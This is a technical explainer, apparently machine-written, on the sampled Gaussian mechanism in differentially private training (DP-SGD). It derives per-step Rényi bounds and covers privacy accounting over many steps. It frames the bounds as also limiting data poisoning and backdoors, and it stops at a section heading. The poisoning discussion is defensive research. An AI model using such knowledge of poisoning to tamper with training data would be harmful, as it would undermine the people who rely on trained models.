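# The sampled Gaussian mechanism: how noisy training on random batches bounds the effect of individual and poisoned examples

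## What is the sampled Gaussian mechanism, and why train with it?

The sampled Gaussian mechanism picks a random subset of a dataset's entries, computes a quantity from them that no single entry can shift by more than a fixed distance, and adds noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution before releasing the result. It is mainly used to train neural networks, where it runs once at every training step, often thousands of times in all. This training method is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Its purpose is to provably limit how much the finished model can depend on any one training example.

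People want such a limit for two reasons. The older one is privacy, because language models can reproduce their training text word for word, including personal details. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) gives this as the reason for training a model with DP-SGD from the first step. The other is tampering, because training data often come from the open web or from crowds of contributors, and someone who plants records there may be able to steer the model.

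### From ordinary training to DP-SGD

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a record, meaning one training example, such as a photograph with its label. The gradient g(x) of the loss on record x is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a random batch B of records, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a small distance the other way:

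θ ← θ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ g(x), summed over the records x in B,

where η is the learning rate. Nothing in this formula limits the length of g(x). A photograph with a badly wrong label can have a gradient longer than all the others in its batch put together, and it then more or less decides where the step goes.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, changed the step. In their version, the training program does the following:

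1. Include each record in the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a fixed value C, scale it down to length C, and otherwise leave it alone. In symbols, ḡ(x) = g(x) / max(1, ‖g(x)‖/C).
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
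6. Divide by L, the expected batch size, and update the parameters:

θ ← θ − η · (1/L) · (Σ ḡ(x) + z), with z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I).

DP-SGD is in one sense a modest change to a familiar algorithm. It becomes ordinary small-batch training when σ = 0 and C is infinite, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out.

Each record's gradient has to be clipped separately, because clipping only the average would limit the length of the step but still let one record determine the step's direction. Many people who train deep networks also clip gradients to keep training stable, but clipping the average is usually enough for that. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that clipping each record separately makes one pass over the data 10 to 30 times slower than in ordinary training.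 Per-record clipping also distorts the average gradient, which may point in quite a different direction if C is too small. A larger C means more noise, because the noise has standard deviation σC. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C near the median length of the unclipped gradients.

If the program clipped gradients but added no noise, an observer who knew the parameters before and after the step, and which other records were in the batch, could compute the sum of the other clipped gradients, subtract it from the total, and recover the remaining one exactly. Making C very small would not help, because the observer could still recover the gradient exactly. The threat model of Abadi and colleagues assumes a similarly well-informed adversary, who knows the training procedure, sees the parameters, and may control some or even all of the other records, as can happen when a crowd supplies the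 data. Adding noise prevents exact recovery. A record shifts the sum by at most C, while the noise in the direction of that shift has standard deviation σC. With σ = 3, the record moves the centre of the noisy sum's distribution by at most a third of a standard deviation, so a single noisy sum is weak evidence of whether the record was in the batch.

The random draw adds to the observer's uncertainty. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) gives the intuition that a step can leak nothing about a record that is not in its batch. When q is small, a given record is left out of nearly every step, and the observer does not know which ones. For suitable noise, the privacy loss from a step falls roughly with the square of q. This added protection depends on keeping the draw secret, because only the noise would protect the records from someone who could see the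 batches.

The divisor L in the last step is a constant that the program fixes in advance. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) writes the same update with the actual batch size as the divisor. The divisor then changes by one when a record is added or removed, and the noise on the sum was not scaled to hide that change.

Training adds noise at each step because clipping bounds how far one record can move the parameters in that step. Training in the ordinary way and adding noise once, to the finished parameters, would be simpler, but nobody has, in general, a useful bound on how far one record can move the parameters of a deep network over a whole run. Abadi and colleagues write that noise large enough for the worst case would destroy the utility of the model.

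### What the guarantee bounds

Two datasets are neighbouring if they are identical except that one contains an extra record. Some papers use a different definition, in which the two datasets have the same size and differ in one record. The choice affects the numbers because adding or removing a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, whereas swapping one record for another can change it by up to 2C if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. This report uses the add-or-remove definition unless otherwise stated.

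The sensitivity of a quantity is the largest possible distance between its values on two neighbouring datasets, before noise is added. For the sum of clipped gradients, the sensitivity is C. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore σ times the sensitivity, so the privacy analysis depends on σ but not on C.

A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

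Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Because D and D′ can be swapped, the inequality holds in both directions. The set S stands for any event, such as "the trained network labels this photograph a truck". Setting δ to zero here makes ε easier to understand. The last column of the table describes an observer who initially thinks D and D′ are equally likely to have produced the model, and who then inspects the model as closely as they like.

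| ε | e^ε | An event with probability 1% on one dataset has at most this probability on the other | Even odds can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

A guarantee with an ε of 0.1 is strong, but one with an ε of 8 rules out almost nothing about a single event. A mechanism may well do better than its proven bound.

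The term δ is a small allowance for failure. Abadi and colleagues want it below 1/N, where N is the number of records. With δ at about 1/N, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0.

The definition compares two probability distributions over trained models. DP-SGD makes random choices at every step, so repeated training on one dataset produces different models, and each dataset corresponds to a distribution over possible models. Two particular models may differ in every parameter, whether they were trained on neighbouring datasets or on the same one. The guarantee limits how much the frequency of each kind of model can differ between neighbouring datasets. If 3% of training runs on D produce a network that labels the photograph a truck, then with ε = 1 and negligible δ, between 1.1% and 8.2% of runs on D′ do too. Anyone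 who trains only once has a single draw from the distribution and cannot tell from that model alone whether it is typical.

Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe the same thing as a game in which an adversary examines the model and has to guess whether its training set contained a certain person's record. In the version for a single step of DP-SGD in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), the adversary knows q, σ and both candidate datasets, but not which dataset was used. A bound that holds against this adversary also holds against weaker ones.

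The bound on the noisy gradient also applies to the model, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. Anything computed from a private output without using the data again is at least as private as that output. The update can therefore use the noisy gradient freely, as *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains. The next step uses the data again, so it needs fresh noise and adds to the total privacy loss.

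### Why the same bound matters for poisoning

Poisoning means adding, removing or changing training records to alter what the trained model does. The attacker changes only the data, not the training program.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs in which the extra record comes from an attacker who studied all the others and tailored it to them. It therefore limits both what one record can reveal and what it can change. In the photograph example, if one record can raise the chance of the label "truck" from 3% to at most 8.2%, an observer who sees that label learns little about whether the record was in the training set. An attacker who plants the record to get that label gains at most 5.2 percentage points.

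The idea is not specific to DP-SGD. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which presents a different kind of defence, notes that models insensitive to a change in a single sample would help against both privacy attacks and poisoning. Strobel and Shokri likewise find that privacy and resistance to poisoning fit together well, unlike privacy and several other desirable properties of a model, but they add that the existing measures of the two differ somewhat. Differential privacy considers the worst-case change to one record, while work on poisoning usually considers changes to groups of records. For example, the general attacker in *Run-Off Election* (2023) may insert, delete or modify training images. Under the add-or-remove relation, a modified image counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. Extending a bound for one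 record to a proof that a prediction withstands changes to many takes much more work.

### Where the mechanism comes from

The oldest part of the mechanism is adding noise in proportion to sensitivity. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) considered a trusted server that answers questions about a sensitive database by returning the true answer plus random noise from a carefully chosen distribution. In another paper that year, Dwork and colleagues discussed Gaussian noise and introduced the δ term needed to analyze it.

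Random sampling came next as a privacy tool. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, trace its first analysis to Kasiviswanathan and co-workers. Their paper *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) includes an example that uses sampling without any added noise. The task is to find a hidden string of bits from records that each supply one linear equation about it. The algorithm gives up half the time at random, so that a failure reveals little. Otherwise it keeps each record with probability ε/4, solves the resulting equations, and outputs one solution at random. Adding one consistent equation at most halves the set of solutions, so it can at most double the chance of any given answer. Because each record is used so rarely, its effect on the overall probabilities stays within a factor of e^ε (for ε up to 1/2).

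Private versions of gradient descent existed before 2016. *Beyond Membership* (2025) lists papers by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2012 and by Song and co-workers from 2013 among the origins of DP-SGD. Abadi and colleagues put sampling and Gaussian noise together in the form above and worked out a much tighter way of adding up the privacy cost over many steps. Their early results show what the protection cost at the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network reached 67% accuracy at ε = 2 and 73% at ε = 8, against about 80% without privacy. Mironov and colleagues then treated the combination as an object in its own right, under the name it now has. For any function f with sensitivity 1, they define it as

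SG(S) = f(random subset of S, each element included with probability q) + N(0, σ²I).

DP-SGD is the case in which f is the sum of clipped gradients, measured in units of C.

Google and Meta now use DP-SGD, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, and Meta maintains an open-source implementation called Opacus. Differential privacy is common enough that NIST, the US standards agency, has issued guidelines for judging software vendors' claims about it. *VaultGemma*, a language model with one billion parameters, is an example of DP-SGD at scale. Google trained it for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.61. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Google's tests detected no memorized training text, but private training lowered the model's quality to about that of ordinary models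 from some five years earlier.

### A running example

A smaller training run makes the mathematics easier to follow. The settings come from *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), which trains an image classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The expected batch size is 128, so q = 128/50,000 = 0.00256. The noise multiplier is σ = 3 and the clipping length is C = 1. An epoch is the number of steps that process 50,000 images on average, so the 8 epochs of training take 8 × 50,000/128 = 3,125 steps.

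Because each image enters each batch independently, the batches vary in size, mostly between about 105 and 150 images. An image is used in 8 of the 3,125 steps on average, and about 17 of the 50,000 images are expected never to be used. At each step the noise has standard deviation 3 in every coordinate of the sum, or about 0.023 after division by 128. VaultGemma's much larger batches reduce the corresponding figure to roughly a millionth of its clipping length, which is much of the reason for using batches of that size.

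The classifier is a ResNet18, a common image network, and starts with parameters from earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. That earlier training was not private, so the guarantee covers only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It does not bound the effect of an attacker who tampered with ImageNet.

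## How much can one noisy step depend on a single record?

A training run repeats the same noisy step thousands of times, so a bound for the whole run starts with a bound for one step. This requires finding how much, in the worst case, the distribution of the noisy sum can differ between a dataset with a given record and the same dataset without it.

The (ε, δ) definition is awkward for Gaussian noise. The noise can take any value, and a sufficiently extreme noisy sum can be arbitrarily more likely with the record than without it, so no finite ε works with δ = 0. A step with Gaussian noise instead satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs. In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) objects that picking one point on the curve leaves out important information about the mechanism, and proposes a different measure of distance.

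### Rényi divergence

For two distributions P and Q, the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is a number greater than 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(z)/Q(z))^α], with z drawn from Q.

Here P(z) and Q(z) are the densities at z. The ratio P(z)/Q(z) averages to 1 under Q, whatever P is. Raising the ratio to the power α before averaging measures how much it varies around 1, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Larger orders give more weight to the outputs with the largest ratios. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that the divergence never decreases as α grows. As α goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the ε of differential privacy with δ = 0.

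A mechanism M satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρ for every pair of neighbouring datasets, taken in either order. Mironov shows that two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means one unit apart have divergence α/(2σ²), so for a step that uses every record, with σ = 3, the divergence at order 2 is 1/9. The main reason for measuring a single step this way is that the bounds for successive steps at the same order add up.

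### From millions of dimensions to one

The noisy sum in DP-SGD has one coordinate per network parameter, and its distribution depends on every record in the dataset. Mironov and colleagues show that the worst-case effect of a single record on this distribution depends on neither the number of parameters nor the other records.

Write f(B) for the sum of the clipped gradients in batch B, measured in units of C, so that adding one record moves f(B) by at most 1. Let D′ be the dataset D with one extra record x. When the program trains on D, it draws batch B with some probability p_B and outputs a Gaussian vector centred at f(B). The output distribution is therefore a mixture, with one Gaussian for each possible batch:

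M(D) = Σ p_B · N(f(B), σ²I), summed over the batches B.

On D′, the program draws the records of D exactly as before and makes one more draw for x, which enters with probability q:

M(D′) = Σ p_B · [(1 − q) · N(f(B), σ²I) + q · N(f(B ∪ {x}), σ²I)].

The weights p_B are the same in both lines because the draw for x is independent of the others. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives an example with dependent draws, in which the program uses the whole dataset with probability q and no records otherwise. Each record still enters a batch with probability q, but sampling gives no meaningful protection because the presence of any other record in the batch would reveal that x was there too.

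Rényi divergence is quasi-convex, meaning that the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the largest divergence between a matching pair of components. For orders up to 1, the average divergence over the pairs is also an upper bound, but this stronger property fails for larger orders. Quasi-convexity makes it enough to bound the divergence for each fixed batch B and take the largest bound. The result holds even against an adversary who knows which other records the program drew, as long as they do not know whether it drew x.

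With B fixed, subtracting f(B) from both distributions does not change the divergence between them. One is now a Gaussian centred at zero. The other is centred at zero with probability 1 − q and, with probability q, at the vector f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B), whose length c is at most 1. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until this vector lies along the first one. Every other coordinate then contains independent noise with the same distribution in both cases. Rényi divergence adds up over independent coordinates (Bun and Steinke, *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, 2016), so these coordinates contribute zero, and the worst case does not depend on the number of parameters in the model.

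Only the length c is left. A shift of c under noise σ is, after rescaling, a shift of 1 under the larger noise σ/c. Anyone who held a noisy value with shift 1 and noise σ could produce the noisier version by adding independent Gaussian noise with variance (σ/c)² − σ². That is post-processing, which cannot increase the divergence, so the worst case is c = 1. What remains is a comparison between two distributions on a line:

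- without the record, μ₀ = N(0, σ²)
- with the record, μ = (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²).

The mechanism satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy whenever ρ is at least as large as the Rényi divergence of order α between these two distributions in both directions. The paper's printed theorem has the inequalities reversed, but its proof establishes the version given here. Abadi and colleagues had started from the same pair in 2016, assuming without loss of generality that the other gradients summed to zero, a step the later proof justifies.

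No analysis could give a tighter bound than this pair does without further assumptions about the data. If every other record has a zero gradient and x has a gradient of length C or more, the first coordinate of the noisy sum has exactly these two distributions with and without x. Ordinary training data rarely look like that, but the guarantee has to cover every dataset.

The reduction to one dimension depends on how the program draws batches and on which datasets count as neighbours. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) studies batches of fixed size, with neighbouring datasets that differ by the replacement of one record. The original record and its replacement can shift the sum in different directions, so the worst case is generally a pair of two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures whose centres form an isosceles triangle. For small q, the Rényi divergence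 of order α is then about α(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²))q². With σ = 3, this is a little over five times the divergence for independent sampling with one record added or removed.

### Which direction is worse

The definition requires a bound in both orders, D_α(μ‖μ₀) and D_α(μ₀‖μ). The first of these is always the larger.

The difference is easy to see at extreme outputs. The ratio of the two densities at a point z is

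r(z) = μ(z)/μ₀(z) = 1 − q + q · e^((2z − 1)/(2σ²)).

This ratio grows without limit as the noisy sum increases, so an unusually large sum can be overwhelming evidence that the record was in the dataset. As the sum decreases, the ratio never falls below 1 − q, because most batches would omit the record even if it were in the dataset. Even certainty that the record was not in the batch would therefore be only weak evidence that it was not in the dataset. With q = 0.00256, no single output can lower the odds that the dataset contains the record by more than about 0.26%.

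That argument settles the matter only for very high orders. To cover all orders, Mironov and colleagues pair each point z with its mirror image 1 − z. The reflection swaps N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²). If the record's presence multiplies the density at z by r > 1, it multiplies the density at 1 − z by some r′ < 1. A line of algebra shows that r · r′ is at least 1, so the proportional rise is at least as large as the fall. Each pair of points therefore contributes at least as much to the first divergence as to the second. This pairing argument works for any noise distribution symmetric about its centre, including Laplace noise, a common alternative to the Gaussian.

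This result also simplifies the calculation, because the larger divergence is much easier to compute. It has the simple density μ₀ in the denominator and expands into a short sum, whereas the smaller one has the mixture in the denominator.

### An exact formula

Write A for the average of r(z)^α when z is drawn from μ₀, so that the cost of one step at order α is ln(A)/(α − 1). When α is a whole number, the binomial theorem expands (1 − q + q · w)^α, where w = e^((2z − 1)/(2σ²)) is the density ratio between the two Gaussians. The average of w^k under μ₀ is exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)). Putting the two together gives

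A = Σ C(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)), summed over k = 0, 1, …, α,

where C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. The formula is exact for the worst-case pair. For fractional orders the same expansion gives two infinite series, which Mironov and colleagues sum numerically, and Google's open-source privacy library includes their program.

At order 2 the sum has three terms:

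A = (1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) + q² · e^(1/σ²) = 1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

In the running example, q = 0.00256 and σ = 3, so q² is about 6.55 × 10⁻⁶ and e^(1/9) − 1 is about 0.1175. The order-2 Rényi divergence for one step is ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), or about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. Without sampling, it would be 1/9, roughly 144,000 times as large.

### Why the cost falls with the square of q

A given record takes part in a fraction q of the steps, so one might expect sampling to reduce the cost by a factor of q. The formula gives a reduction of about q². The factor exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)) equals 1 both for k = 0 and for k = 1. If it equalled 1 for every k, the terms would be ordinary binomial probabilities and would sum to 1, and the cost would be zero. All of the cost therefore comes from the terms with k of 2 or more, and each of those contains at least q². When q is small and α is not too large, the k = 2 term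 dominates and the cost is approximately

α · q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2, which for large σ is close to q² · α/(2σ²).

This is the cost without sampling multiplied by q².

Abadi and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a way that makes the reason clearer. The record's presence changes the density at z by a relative amount q(w − 1), which is positive at some outputs and negative at others. Both densities integrate to 1, so these changes average to zero and the term proportional to q disappears. What remains is their spread, measured by the average squared change, which is proportional to q².

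Adding a record x still changes the chance of a single event in proportion to q. Suppose an event has a 3% chance in a step without x. If the step used every record, adding x could raise that chance to 6.1% when σ = 3. With sampling, x is in the batch with probability q = 0.256%, so adding it raises the chance to at most 3.008%.

An older result about sampling has the same linear form. If a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, running it on a random sample that includes each record with probability q satisfies the definition with

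ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = q · δ.

For small ε this is roughly qε. With ε = 1 and the running example's q, ε′ is about 0.0044. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* proves the rule and shows that it cannot be improved for mechanisms in general. The proof that it cannot be improved uses a mechanism that gives a randomized yes-or-no answer to whether its input contains any ones.

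The two results are consistent because ε limits the most revealing output, while a Rényi divergence of moderate order reflects how revealing a step is on average. The average matters more over thousands of steps, because the small pieces of evidence from different steps partly cancel.

### A closed-form bound and its limits

The binomial sum is easy to compute but hard to read. Mironov and colleagues also prove a simpler bound: the cost of one step at order α is at most

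2αq²/σ²,

provided that q is at most 1/5, σ is at least 4, and α satisfies both

α ≤ ½σ²L − 2 ln σ

and

α ≤ (½σ²L² − ln 5 − 2 ln σ) / (L + ln(qα) + 1/(2σ²)),

where L = ln(1 + 1/(q(α − 1))).

The proof splits the line at the point where the density ratio r reaches α/(α − 1). To the left of this point, it uses the inequality (1 + w)^α ≤ 1 + αw + α(α − 1)w², where w now stands for r − 1. This part needs no conditions and contributes at most q²α(α − 1)(e^(1/σ²) − 1) beyond the leading 1. When σ is at least 4, that is no more than 1.1 · q²α(α − 1)/σ². The limits on α are needed only for the part to the right, where the ratio is large, and they keep its contribution to at most 0.9 · q²α(α − 1)/σ². Together, the two parts add at most 2q²α(α − 1)/σ² to the leading 1. For small q, this bound is about four times the true value. The inequality accounts for a factor of two, because its last coefficient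 is twice the one in a Taylor expansion, and most of the rest comes from the allowance for the right-hand tail.

Some limit on α is unavoidable. The last term of the binomial sum is q^α · exp(α(α − 1)/(2σ²)). The first factor shrinks exponentially in α, but the second grows with the exponential of α², so the term becomes very large once α passes roughly 2σ² ln(1/q). High orders give the most weight to very large noisy sums, which are almost conclusive evidence that the record was in the batch. Sampling only makes those outputs rarer by a factor of q, which does little to offset their very large likelihood ratio at high orders.

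In the running example the change comes at about order 107. The table gives the cost of a single step.

| Order α | Without sampling | With sampling, exact | 2αq²/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 0.44 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 | 1.78 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 64 | 3.56 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 128 | 7.11 | 1.10 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Between orders 64 and 128, the exact Rényi divergence rises by a factor of more than 40,000. At order 128 the closed-form expression is too small by a factor of nearly 6,000, so anyone who used it there would claim a guarantee that the mechanism does not have. The theorem covers no row of this table, because σ = 3 is below its minimum of 4. The expression is still a valid upper bound in the first four rows, but we know this only from the exact calculation.

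The stated limits on α are also stricter than necessary. With σ = 4 and the same q, they allow whole-number orders up to 21, but the bound holds up to about order 190.

This behaviour at high orders affects which privacy definitions suit the mechanism. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, the definition in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, requires the divergence at every order α to stay below a fixed multiple of α. At very high orders the sampled mechanism's divergence approaches that of the unsampled one, so sampling brings no benefit under this definition. Rényi differential privacy bounds the divergence at one order at a time, so the analyst can choose orders below the jump.

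Abadi and colleagues, and Bun and co-workers in a 2018 paper, gave earlier bounds with the same dependence on q². The 2018 paper is about a truncated version of concentrated differential privacy, which restricts the range of orders for this reason.

| Bound | Cost of one step at order α | Conditions | Sampling and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | q²α/((1 − q)σ²) + O(q³α³/σ³) | σ ≥ 1, q < 1/(16σ), α ≤ 1 + σ² ln(1/(qσ)) | independent draws, add or remove |
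| Bun and co-workers | 6αq²/σ² | q ≤ 1/10, σ ≥ √5, α ≤ ½σ² ln(1/q) | fixed-size batch, replace one |
| Mironov and colleagues | 2αq²/σ² | q ≤ 1/5, σ ≥ 4, two limits on α | independent draws, add or remove |

The 2016 bound has the smallest leading term, but its remainder has an unspecified constant, so it describes what happens as q approaches zero and does not give a number for a particular training run. The constants 6 and 2 are not directly comparable because the two results use different sampling schemes and different definitions of neighbouring datasets. Of the three bounds, only the 2019 one gives a definite number for the mechanism as DP-SGD uses it.

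These formulas are mostly useful for seeing how the privacy loss depends on q, σ and α. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of about 0.61 is too small for any of them to apply, and the running example meets the conditions of only the two older ones. The exact sum is better for computing a guarantee.

### What a computer has checked

Proofs about differential privacy are easy to get slightly wrong, and some researchers have started to write them in proof assistants, programs that check every logical step. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (Sato, 2026) presents a draft library of about 18,000 lines for one such program, Isabelle. The library handles continuous distributions, including the Gaussian, while earlier work on Rényi differential privacy in Lean, another proof assistant, covered discrete ones.

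The library contains checked proofs of the following results:

- Rényi differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.
- The costs of successive steps add up, even when later steps depend on earlier outputs.
- The Gaussian mechanism without sampling costs α/(2σ²) for a function of sensitivity 1, with a version for vectors.
- Three different formulas convert a Rényi guarantee into an (ε, δ) guarantee.

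Sampling is in the library too, but only through a rough rule. If replacing one record costs ρ at order α when that record is in the batch, the rule bounds the cost after sampling by

1/(α − 1) · ln(1 − q + q · e^((α−1)ρ)).

This grows linearly with q when q is small. For the running example's settings at order 2, Sato's theorem gives about 0.0014 per pass through a batch, more than 1,800 times the 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ above. The gap is partly because Sato's neighbouring datasets differ by replacement, which doubles the sensitivity. The library does not include the reduction to one dimension, the comparison of the two directions, the binomial formula or any bound that falls with q².

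Sato tried to formalize the 2016 bound and reports a technical gap in it, with counterexamples. In one, D is empty and D′ contains a single record, so the divergence in one direction is infinite. This would contradict the bound.

However, the counterexample concerns a different algorithm. Sato's version draws fresh noise for each record in the batch and updates the parameters after each one. If the batch is empty, it adds no noise, and the output is exactly zero. Any nonzero output therefore proves that the dataset contained the record. The mechanism in Abadi and colleagues' lemma adds noise once, to the whole sum, even when the batch is empty. For the same two datasets, its output distributions are N(0, σ²) and (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²), the worst-case pair from before. Their divergence is finite and of order q².

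The bound therefore holds despite the objection, but only if the noise is the same with and without the record. Otherwise the terms proportional to q do not cancel. A training program that skipped the noise on empty batches, or scaled it to the number of records drawn, would lose the guarantee.

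## How is the effect of one record added up over thousands of steps?

Each noisy step of a training run starts from the parameters that the earlier steps produced. Combining the steps' privacy guarantees into one guarantee for the run is called composition, and a procedure that does this is called a privacy accountant. Under the simplest rule, given in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), running k algorithms that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy satisfies (kε, kδ)-differential privacy.

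In the running example, the total δ is 10⁻⁵, half of 1/N for 50,000 images. Each of the 3,125 steps can have a δ of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. At that δ, a single step has an ε of about 0.0081, and the ε values of all the steps add up to 25.4. This guarantee is worthless because e^25.4 is more than 100 billion. The correct ε for the same run and the same total δ is about 0.158.

### Why adding ε values wastes the budget

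The reason for the gap is easiest to see by following a single output. Write P for the worst-case distribution of the noisy sum with the record and Q for the one without it (μ and μ₀ in the previous section). The privacy loss at an output z is

ℓ(z) = ln(P(z)/Q(z)).

A positive loss is evidence that the record was in the dataset, and a negative loss is evidence that it was not. Since z is random, the loss is a random variable too.

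When the record is present, the loss of one step in the running example has a mean of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ and a standard deviation of about 0.00088. Over many steps, the mean of the total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps but stays small, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root because the steps' losses mostly cancel. After 3,125 steps, the total loss has a mean of 0.0012 and a standard deviation of 0.049. Adding the single-step ε values ignores this cancellation. It treats every step as if its loss were 0.0081, which is more than nine standard deviations above the mean, and always in the same direction.

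Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this cancellation in 2010 to prove what is now called advanced composition. As Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it, k steps with parameters (ε, δ) together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differential privacy, where

ε′ = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With the best split of the 10⁻⁵ between δ′ and the steps, the theorem gives an ε of about 2.6 for the running example. This is ten times smaller than the result of simple addition, but still about sixteen times too large. The theorem uses only one (ε, δ) pair per step, so its bound must hold even if every step's loss is always close to +ε or −ε, and the real losses are usually far smaller.

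A better theorem about pairs would not solve this, because any single pair leaves out most of a Gaussian step's curve. Finding the exact guarantee for a sequence of different pairs is also hard. Murtagh and Vadhan showed that it is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. All the practical accountants for DP-SGD keep more information about each step than a single pair.

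### The moments accountant

Abadi and colleagues tracked the moments of the privacy loss. For a positive number λ, they bounded ln E[e^(λℓ)], where ℓ is the privacy loss of one step, in the worst case over neighbouring datasets and all possible outputs of the earlier steps. The total loss of a run is the sum of the steps' losses, so e^(λ · total) is a product with one factor per step. The expected value of each factor is at most its worst-case bound, whatever the earlier steps output. The product of these bounds therefore limits E[e^(λ · total)], so adding the logarithmic bounds for each step gives a bound on ln E[e^(λ · total)] for the whole run.

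This is the same quantity as the Rényi divergence from the previous section in different units. As Mironov and colleagues explain, the moment at λ is λ times the divergence of order λ + 1. A Rényi accountant accordingly does three things:

1. Compute the cost of one step at each of many orders α.
2. Multiply each cost by the number of steps, or add the costs if the steps differ.
3. Convert each total to an ε for the chosen δ, and keep the smallest.

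The conversion comes from Markov's inequality. The chance that the total loss exceeds ε is at most E[e^((α−1) · loss)] · e^(−(α−1)ε). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (total cost at order α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The first term grows with α and the second shrinks. The table shows the balance for the running example at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Order α | Total cost of 3,125 steps | ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) | ε |
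|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0024 | 11.51 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 0.019 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.039 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 0.079 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 96 | 0.119 | 0.12 | 0.240 |
| 128 | about 3,400 | 0.09 | about 3,400 |

The best order is 96, not far below about 107, where the privacy loss per step jumps. A much smaller δ would favor a higher order, but the jump would limit how high the order could usefully go.

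Abadi and colleagues report that, for a different run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best composition theorem for (ε, δ) pairs gave an ε of 9.34 and the moments accountant gave 1.26. They also proved that the noise multiplier needs to grow only in proportion to q√(T · ln(1/δ))/ε, where T is the number of steps, so four times as many steps need twice the noise for the same ε.

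Markov's inequality gives away some of the gain. The exact δ for a given ε is not the chance that the loss exceeds ε but the smaller quantity

δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−ℓ))], with ℓ drawn when the record is present.

A loss only just above ε contributes almost nothing to it. Keeping the factor 1 − e^(ε−ℓ) in the argument, instead of replacing it by 1, leads to a sharper conversion:

ε = (total cost at order α) + (ln(1/δ) − ln α)/(α − 1) + ln(1 − 1/α).

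The best order for the running example is now about 77, and ε falls from 0.240 to 0.176. The training hasn't changed, so two papers can report quite different values of ε for identical runs if their accounting software uses different conversions.

### Following the whole distribution of the loss

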